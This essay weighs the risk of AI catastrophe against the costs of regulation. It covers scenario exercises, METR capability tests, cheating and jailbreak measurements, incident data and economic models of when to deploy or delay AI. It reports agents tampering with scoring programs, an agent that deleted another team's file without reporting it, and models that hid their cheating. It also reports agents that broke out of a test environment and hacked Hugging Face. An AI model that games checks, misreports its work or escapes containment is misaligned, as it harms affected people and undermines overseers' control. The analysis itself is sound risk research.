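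Even a total with a very wide range can be useful. Two experts who disagree about it can identify the step where they differ, and a regulator can see which figure a guardrail would change. Better safeguards against misuse, for example, would lower the second figure. But the total covers only one route to one harm, so the regulator would have to add the other routes, including any that nobody has thought of.

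### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more of those routes. It sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Analysts tend to neglect the last two groups because they assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record, a habit the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

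One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A second group, made up of insurance underwriters or people with similar experience, estimates how likely the catastrophe is to happen over a given period and how much damage it would do. An agency combines their estimates with others based on real events, publishes the result and commissions another story.

A usable story has to name the people and machines, put the events in order, and include at least one turning point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI tool to design a nerve agent, makes five vials of it in a laboratory and contaminates twenty New York subway cars during the morning rush. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. Underwriters can use this story much more easily than the phrase "AI-enabled terrorism", because the number of passengers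 limits the number of direct casualties. The story also suggests countermeasures, such as watching for suspicious requests to AI tools and checking laboratories for the materials.

The arithmetic is the same as an insurer's:

expected loss per year = λ × ξ

where λ is the expected number of such events in a year and ξ is the average loss from each. If underwriters give a scenario a rate of 1 in 1,000 years and a loss of $200 billion, it adds $200 million a year to the estimated risk. An analyst who relies on history, and has a one-in-four chance of thinking of the scenario anyway, would on average count $50 million and miss the other $150 million.

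This calculation treats the underwriters' figures as correct. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the loss estimates but assume they average out to zero. If the underwriters all overestimate or all underestimate, each new story adds to the error. The agency must also avoid counting the same attack twice when stories overlap. A more detailed story is less likely to happen exactly as written, so underwriters need to know how closely an event must match it to count.

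### Inflated fears

Paying people to imagine disasters might make regulators too fearful. Carpenter and colleagues examine this danger using the idea of a "red line event", a scenario whose expected loss is so large that a regulator would prohibit or delay AI. If the writers are alarmed but the underwriters are not, the underwriters can assign a horrifying story a probability close to zero, which may calm people who had heard only the story. This is the main reason to keep writers and underwriters separate.

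If both groups are alarmed, a single scenario can push the estimate over the threshold, and a regulator might have judged better without the exercise. This danger is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few scenarios to average. One estimate that is $10 billion a year too high raises the average of four scenarios by $2.5 billion, but the average of forty by only $250 million.

The defence works only if underwriters become more sceptical as the imagined disaster grows, and they may not. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, naming a specific cause of extinction seems to have doubled the median estimate, and a detailed story names many causes. The exercise can also give an agency false confidence that, having priced a hundred stories, it has covered nearly everything. Carpenter and colleagues concede that it could then underestimate dangers nobody has imagined. They also warn regulators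 not to choose the strictest response merely because somebody can write a story about the end of the world.

An AI system that worked against its overseers might choose the actions that published scenarios leave out. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

### Copying the terrorism-insurance exercise

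Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, US insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023, with 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium that the wind carried about ten kilometres. Insurers had to estimate the property damage, the business interruption and the medical costs of workers in the area. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (August 2026), Carpenter proposed that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

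This seems well worth doing for attacks on hospitals, banks or power grids. Insurers know what they have insured and where, and the exercise would not require anyone to buy AI insurance, which would be a separate guardrail. But the Atlanta exercise mainly estimated what the bomb would cost if it went off, so repeating it unchanged for AI would improve estimates of the size of the loss and leave the probability as uncertain as before. It would also miss losses that no policy covers, such as extinction, after which no insurer could pay out, and a permanent loss of human control, which has no obvious price.

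### Tests of ability

Test results can narrow some of the ranges. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks that skilled people have also attempted and records how long the people needed. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

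The abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026), so the testers have had to build longer ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Such comparisons are also imprecise, because people work at different speeds. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning 27 hours into about 12 or 62.

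Equal steps on METR's scale also don't mean equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models also do worse where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

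METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

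Outsiders cannot fully check this work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. The public has to rely on METR's judgement for much of the argument, but a regulator with the power to demand the documents would not.

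Even with this access, METR gave no probability of catastrophe. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the November assessment as a sign that AI might be less than a year from fully automating its own improvement, and thought this would probably kill everyone. Both could be right, because METR was judging July's models and Mowshowitz was writing about their successors.

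An analyst would need to know who uses the model, what it does when nobody checks, and how well people can defend themselves to convert a time horizon into a probability of catastrophe. In the pathogen example, greater ability might raise the second and third figures, but nobody has established by how much. Failing a test is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model might have passed with better instructions or tools.

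### Tests of behaviour

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

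*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that such a model may behave worse when more is at stake. Cheating can also be hard to uncover. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

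A cheating rate alone does not give the probability of a catastrophe, because almost all cheating does little damage. Suppose people give an agent a million tasks a day like those in the test. At a rate of 0.8 percent, it would cheat about 2.9 million times a year. If one cheat in a billion led to a catastrophe, the risk would be about 0.3 percent a year. If it were one in a trillion, the risk would be a thousand times smaller. Neither Gray Swan's test nor any other test of everyday tasks can distinguish between these cases. A model that cheats 78 times as often as another is also not necessarily 78 times as dangerous, since a more capable model may cheat rarely but do more harm when it does.

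The rate also depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and had its work accepted, 94 percent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A company that tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they will cheat in a team.

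Gray Swan's misuse tests fit the pathogen example better. They measure how often people succeed when they try to get round a model's safeguards and obtain help with biological weapons. The success rate per attempt is 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried twenty times would have a 44 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 72 percent chance against Neon. In practice, the developer might block the account after the third attempt, or the help might turn out to be useless. The regulator therefore still has to guess how the measured rate relates to the share of attempts in which a model gives indispensable help.

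### Incidents and software flaws

Real events avoid one weakness of tests, which is that somebody has to design them. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In Carpenter and colleagues' terms, this kind of escape is now an observed event rather than an imagined one, so nobody can reasonably give it a probability of zero.

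One event is not enough to estimate a rate precisely, however. If such escapes happen at random and people have seen exactly one in a given period, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average in that period runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, a roughly 220-fold range.

Larger collections of incidents have a different problem, which is that they don't show how often agents misbehave. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents, and the AI model it used to classify them rated 3.4 percent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many uses of AI they come from. If the number of reports doubled next year, the cause could be worse agents, more people using them, or more users hearing of the site.

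Software flaws are better documented. More than 100,000 were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

If attackers exploit a constant share of flaws and the total doubles, the number they exploit doubles too. At 1.4 percent, they exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. The stable share therefore doesn't show that AI has helped defenders as much as attackers. However, the records count only flaws that people have found, and finding a flaw is the first step towards repairing it. The figures are evidence against the fear that attackers would exploit most of what AI finds. They don't measure how much damage each exploited flaw did, and a single flaw in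 a power grid could matter more than a thousand others.

### What a clean record proves

No AI system has yet caused a disaster that killed millions. Statisticians have a simple rule for interpreting such a record. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its probability per trial could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. The rule of three follows from asking how large the probability *p* could be before a clean record became surprising:

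(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 runs can therefore rule out a failure rate above about 0.03 percent. If people then use the model a million times a day, that still allows up to 300 failures a day.

For catastrophes, the trials are months or years, and there are few of them. OpenAI released ChatGPT 48 months ago. If each month counts as one trial, the absence of a catastrophe since then rules out a hazard above about 6 percent a month, which compounds to more than 50 percent a year. Ruling out a hazard above 1 percent a year this way would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

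The years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release are evidence against the most extreme fears. If the risk had been 10 percent a month, the chance of getting this far without one would have been 0.6 percent. At 1 percent a month, it would have been 62 percent. Someone who in 2022 thought monthly risks of 1 percent and 0.01 percent equally likely should, after four years, have lowered the probability of the higher one only modestly, from 50 to 38 percent.

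Even this calculation assumes that the months are comparable, but a new model with abilities that earlier models lacked has no record. Millions of conversations with one model are not independent trials, because every copy has the same flaws. The absence of extinction is especially weak evidence of safety, since anyone able to look at the record must have survived.

Regulators can learn more from the early steps of a disaster, which happen more often than the disaster itself. If safeguards held in 300 independent attempts to get help with a pathogen, the rule of three would put their failure rate below about 1 percent. That estimate would hold only if the developer noticed every successful attempt, and a competent attacker would hide those.

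## What is lost when AI is delayed or restricted

A guardrail can reduce the risk of a catastrophe and still do more harm than good, because it also holds back things that people would have valued. Delaying a model postpones its benefits, and some are lost entirely if the developer gives up on a product. Companies spend money on compliance, and those that cannot afford it may leave the market, which weakens competition. People also go on suffering harms that AI would have prevented, such as cancers that radiologists miss and software flaws that nobody repairs. A regulator should count these harms only once, so if it has already subtracted the unrepaired flaws from the guardrail's safety benefit, it should not count them again as a loss.

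### Delay and permanent loss

Suppose a new medical tool would eventually save 1,000 lives a year, although doctors would take several years to adopt it. If a three-month delay pushes the whole course of adoption back by three months, it costs 250 lives in the long run, even if hardly anyone would have used the tool in its first three months. In general,

long-run loss from a delay = *d* × *B*

where *d* is the length of the delay in years and *B* is the yearly benefit once adoption is complete. The formula assumes that people would go on using the tool indefinitely. If something better soon replaces it, and arrives on time, the loss is smaller.

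If the developer abandons the tool instead, the loss continues until someone else builds an equivalent. Over ten years without the fully adopted tool, 10,000 more people would die, forty times as many as during the delay. The regulator therefore needs to know whether a guardrail would only postpone a product or stop anyone from building it.

### Benefits that researchers have measured

Some of the best evidence of a medical benefit comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every image in the group without AI. In the other group, the software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each image, and helped them spot tumours. Screening found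 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without, and the rate of false alarms was no higher with AI. AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to earlier results from the same trial reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

The effect on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, is less certain. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial's figures imply that AI helped find about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while only 0.2 fewer were diagnosed before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have gone undiagnosed during that time without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the published results do not include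 deaths.

Based on these figures, a country that screens a million women a year would find about 360 fewer cancers at screening if it introduced the software three months late. The best estimate is that about 50 more would appear as interval cancers, but the true effect could be anything from 150 more to 80 fewer.

The evidence on science is weaker because it relies on scientists' own reports. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI and putting most of that time back into research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the survey's 637 scientists were recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Several of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI.

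Saving scientists time with AI doesn't necessarily increase discoveries at the same rate. About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Of those who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

Bottlenecks limit how much time AI can save. If a project needs four months of analysis and six months of laboratory work, an AI that halves the analysis time shortens the project from ten months to eight. Even if the AI did the analysis instantly, the laboratory work would still take six months, so the laboratory could finish at most 1.67 times as many such projects in the same time.

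### Projected gains

Projections of what AI could do for science are much larger. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions with the company's models and includes scenarios for how far AI could speed up research. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), research output roughly doubles in statistics and computer science in one scenario, and rises as much as sixteenfold if AI automates the whole process. The eightfold difference comes from an assumption about how much AI will eventually do, which data on current use cannot settle.

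Scientists also have high expectations of AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98 percent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents used a ChatGPT plan for academics, so they probably already viewed AI favourably. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the survey had 250 respondents and asked about a hypothetical discovery that would take ten years without AI. Scientists might also produce more work on fewer topics. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that AI increases the impact of individual scientists but narrows what science as a whole studies.

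The largest projected gain is faster economic growth. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and Codreanu and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI could bring a lasting increase in this rate by improving the process of invention. Suppose, as an illustration, that AI raised growth to 3 percent. If the faster growth began a year late, incomes would be about 1 percent lower in every later year than without the delay. If it never began, incomes would be 25 percent lower after thirty years, and the gap would keep widening.

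The potential gains from AI are as uncertain as the risks, because there are no comparable past cases from which to estimate either. Someone who dismisses a 3 percent chance of extinction as guesswork should not treat a sixteenfold increase in research as a known loss from regulation. Likewise, supporters of a guardrail should not ignore a possible cure just because nobody can prove that AI would find it.

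### Drugs and medical devices

The approval of medicines offers decades of evidence on what is lost through caution. Under the US Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug makers pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which agreed in return to review new drugs faster. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years and did harm equivalent to no more than about 56,000. The paper describes the harm figure as an extreme upper bound because it assumes that the law caused every later withdrawal of a drug and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Even on these assumptions, the benefit was at least three times the harm.

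The comparison is less conclusive than it looks because the researchers estimated economic gains and converted them into life-years, rather than counting patients whose lives were saved. Their estimate of harm also covers only withdrawn drugs, and safety problems can take years to emerge. According to PNHP, an American doctors' group, half of withdrawn drugs had been on the market for more than five years, so the worst effects of some recently approved drugs may have been unknown in 2005. *PDUFA and the Increase in Drug Withdrawals* (Clinical Research News, 2014) reports that a later study of 748 drugs found more safety warnings and withdrawals after the law than before it.

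The law still suggests a way to shorten the delays that AI guardrails cause. The FDA became faster while still reviewing drugs, and the fees helped pay for the reviews. A three-month delay for AI safety tests might likewise shrink to one month if the testers had more staff and computers. But the estimate of harm from unsafe drugs has no equivalent for catastrophic AI risk. Researchers can put an upper limit on the damage from an unsafe drug because it harms the people who take it and the FDA can withdraw it.

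Medical devices allow a better comparison because the FDA eased its rules for some types and not for others. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) found that moving devices from the strictest class to the middle one raised patent filings and submissions to the FDA by 140 to 315 percent, while serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise significantly. When the FDA moved devices from the middle class to the lightest, these incidents became less common, and outpatient procedures that used the devices became 32 percent cheaper. Rogers attributes part of the safety gain to lawsuits, because companies that no longer needed FDA clearance lost a legal defence and so had more reason to prevent injuries.

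Fiedler criticized an early version of the study in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, describing the safety results for devices leaving the strictest class as mixed and somewhat noisy. The number of new devices in that group had risen by 2.3 a year from a base of only 0.5, so the large percentages partly reflect the small base.

Rogers studied only established devices, and warns that easing rules early, while people are still discovering how a device can fail, may raise the risk. Rogers's findings therefore support lighter rules for AI tools with a long record of safe use, but offer little support for exempting a model with abilities that no earlier model had. Lawsuits also do little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe if the damages would be far more than it could pay.

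### European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer parallel to AI rules because it governs software. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that about a third of apps disappeared when the regulation took effect and that the rate at which new apps entered the store fell by 47 percent. The paper calculated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps. Many of the apps that were never released would have failed, but some would have become popular, and nobody could have predicted which ones.

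Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had been clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time. Apple's store, also subject to the GDPR, saw no comparable fall. This is a serious objection to blaming the GDPR for the whole drop, though the Oxford researchers accept that the law may have made some apps unviable. Janßen and colleagues avoided the problem of Google's purge by surveying 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already left the market, but it suggests that the GDPR did real damage, though perhaps much less than the headline figure implies.

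*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews studies of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Among their findings, the number of investment deals in European technology start-ups fell by 26 percent, and the law raised the cost of storing data as much as a 20 percent tax would have. Many of the studies found that small firms suffered most. Johnson explains that these estimates are uncertain because the law covered all of Europe at once and changed how foreign companies behaved, which leaves no clean comparison group.

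The benefits are even harder to measure. CNIL's *Cybersecurity* (2025) estimates that the duty to tell people about data breaches has prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of losses from identity theft in the EU since 2018. CNIL enforces the GDPR in France, so it has an interest in the answer, but its estimate covers only one duty and one crime. Johnson describes a survey in which Polish students valued four of the new privacy rights at €6.50 per person per month. If all 450 million EU residents valued them equally, those rights would be worth about €35 billion a year, at least 170 times CNIL's estimate of the yearly savings. The two figures measure different things, and a verdict on the GDPR could depend on which one an analyst uses.

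### The EU AI Act

So far, most evidence on the EU's AI Act comes from forecasts, because its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force postponed many of these duties to 2027 and 2028. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* notes that the proposed delay would not reduce the duties.

*What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by the industry group ACT, cites European Commission assessments that put the cost of compliance for one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. A €300,000 bill would be 30 percent of annual revenue for a start-up that takes in €1 million, but 0.03 percent for a company that takes in €1 billion. A fixed cost like this can therefore weaken competition even if it is trivial for the industry as a whole.

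The savings officials expect from simpler rules are another sign of the burden. Lighter paperwork under the AI Act would save smaller companies at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews (2025). The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives an often-quoted figure of up to €5 billion by 2029, but this covers a whole package of digital rules, so it is not the cost of the AI Act. Neither figure includes products that companies decided not to build, or harms that the rules prevent.

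### Which uses a rule stops

The loss from a guardrail includes only the benefits it delays or prevents, not all the benefits of AI. The Swedish trial finished recruiting women a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the screening software did not depend on today's strongest models. A rule that applied only to new models above a high level of ability would not have covered it. The AI Act's high-risk duties, by contrast, depend largely on a system's purpose, so they can apply to a fairly simple program that screens job applicants.

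When a regulator delays a new model, users lose only its advantage over the best model they can still use. If existing AI saves a scientist seven hours a week and the new model would save nine, the scientist loses 26 hours during a thirteen-week delay, not the full 117 that the new model would have saved.

| Guardrail | What people give up | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay of one new model | Its advantage over existing models for three months | Existing models and specialised tools |
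| Access for approved customers only | The same advantage, for everyone else, while the restriction lasts | Existing tools, and the new model's benefits to approved customers |
| Duties on high-risk uses | The cost of compliance, and products that nobody builds because of it | Uses that the rule does not cover |
| Halt to training stronger models | Everything that stronger models would have added, while the halt lasts | Existing models and improvements in how people use them |

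The most valuable benefits of AI may depend on models that do not exist yet. In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Howell, who studies regulation, argues that most innovation happens at the "bleeding edge", often among people experimenting with free models in their basements, and that early rules could stop it before anyone knows what it would have produced. This is a strong argument against banning freely available models, but a weaker one against testing a few very expensive new ones, because experimenters could keep using the models they already have.

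Even a narrow rule could reduce the value of tools it does not cover. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions in their own field, and that the two kinds complement each other. Holding back a better general model could therefore slow work that also relies on an unrestricted program for predicting protein shapes.

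How much is lost depends on the field and on the length of the restriction. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, so a stronger model might produce useful results within days. A biologist may have to test a predicted protein in living systems, and Hall reports that laboratories can automate only a few kinds of experiment. If a laboratory already has a year's backlog of untested hypotheses, a three-month delay to the next model may hardly change when it finds a new drug. A ten-year halt could delay the discovery far more, since stronger models might have helped choose better experiments or automate them.

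## Weighing risk against benefit when a probability is assumed

Once a regulator has taken a probability of catastrophe from forecasts or scenarios, it can treat that number as correct and compare its options. The usual measure is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. People who agree on the probability can still reach opposite conclusions, because they may put different values on extra wealth, longer lives and people not yet born.

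### How long to run a dangerous AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives a simple model of this choice. An AI makes the economy grow much faster, but it might kill everyone while it runs. Society decides how many years to run it before switching it off. Growth then stops, and if humanity has survived, people keep the income they have reached.

Let *g* be the growth rate while the AI runs, δ the extinction risk per year, and *c*₀ what an average person consumes today. After *T* years, consumption is *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δ*T*). Society chooses *T* to maximise

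e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

where *u*(*c*) is utility, a measure of how good a year of life is for someone who consumes *c*. Death counts as zero. The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they scale every outcome equally.

Running the AI slightly longer brings a gain in proportion to *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. It also brings a loss in proportion to δ × *u*(*c*). Society should therefore keep the AI running as long as

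*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) < *g* / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. This estimate comes from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments pay per death avoided through small cuts in risk. That value is about $10 million for someone with 40 years left to live, so each year is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 or so that the average American consumes in a year.

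Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year. If the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, the ratio of growth to risk is 10. Society should switch the AI on because this ratio exceeds the current value of a year of life, which is 6 years of consumption. That value rises as people grow richer, and they should switch the AI off when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the utility of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and the value of a year of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of *c*/*c*₀, the ratio of consumption to today's level. This value reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's level. At 10 percent annual growth, that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

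If the risk is 2 percent a year, *g*/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on. The same is true for any risk above 1.67 percent a year. A small error in δ could therefore change the recommendation from running the AI for 40 years to never running it, and Jones describes both values of δ as completely made up.

Economists measure how quickly extra wealth loses its value with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If the coefficient is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. Utility is 6 today, and no amount of wealth can raise it to 7. A year of life is then worth 7*c* − 1 times annual consumption, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. The table shows the best choice when the extinction risk is 1 percent a year.

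| Risk aversion | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Years of running the AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider 1.5 a reasonable estimate of people's risk aversion. At that value, the best choice in Jones's model is to run AI for about eight years, with an 8 percent chance of extinction. Their own model includes a case in which AI is certain to exterminate humanity at a known date. With 30 percent growth until then and a discount rate of 3 percent, a planner would accept such an AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after it took over.

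The model also implies that rich and poor people should want different policies. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the US average would accept a risk of up to 4 percent a year for the same growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has less to gain from more money and just as much to lose, so they would accept no more than about 0.8 percent.

Jones's first model favours AI by assuming that the economy does not grow without it. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), which summarises and extends Jones's paper, assumes 2 percent annual growth when the AI is off. With this change, the optimal time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another the AI was no longer worth switching on.

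### Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

Jones also built a model with ordinary growth, in which society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and faces the whole extinction risk on adoption. With risk aversion of 2, an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 percent justifies a risk of up to 4.9 percent. An AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify a risk of at most 7.1 percent. Infinite wealth raises utility from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of 1 in 7 if incomes would otherwise never grow. But ordinary growth would eventually bring part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 1 in 14, or 7.1 percent.

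The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling, because a second century of life is about as good as the first, while a second fortune adds little. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk at 10 percent growth rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live.

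Most of the 29 percent comes from longevity. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year, in addition to the chance of dying. At a 1 percent death rate, a life is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50, discounted years. At 0.5 percent, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. Someone with 50 discounted years would risk losing them for a chance at 67 as long as the risk was no more than 25 percent.

Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In the case of infinite wealth, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not lengthen lives, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

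This result relies on the model's moral assumption that a 10 percent chance of everyone dying is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would reject that assumption, and Jones acknowledges that those who consider extinction worse would want lower limits.

### Launching superintelligence or never launching it

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the argument from longevity much further. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. He supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years.

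If launching superintelligence carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent

Bostrom compares this to surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. A patient with months to live may sensibly accept an operation that is quite likely to kill them, because refusing it is not safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a cure for ageing, everyone now alive will eventually die too.

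The 97 percent figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as the next one. With a discount rate of 3 percent, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the acceptable risk falls to 44 percent. Without discounting, it falls to 33 percent if superintelligence adds just 20 years to people's lives.

### How long to wait

Society can also launch later, when the technology may be safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work lowers the risk by a constant proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. If the risk today is *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best delay is

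*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after it, 1/1,400. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, society should launch at once. In plain terms, waiting pays as long as another year removes more risk from the launch than it adds by letting people die before the cure arrives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays:

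| Extinction risk if launched today | Risk falls 10% a year | The same, with 3% discounting | Risk falls 50% a year, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 4.6 years |

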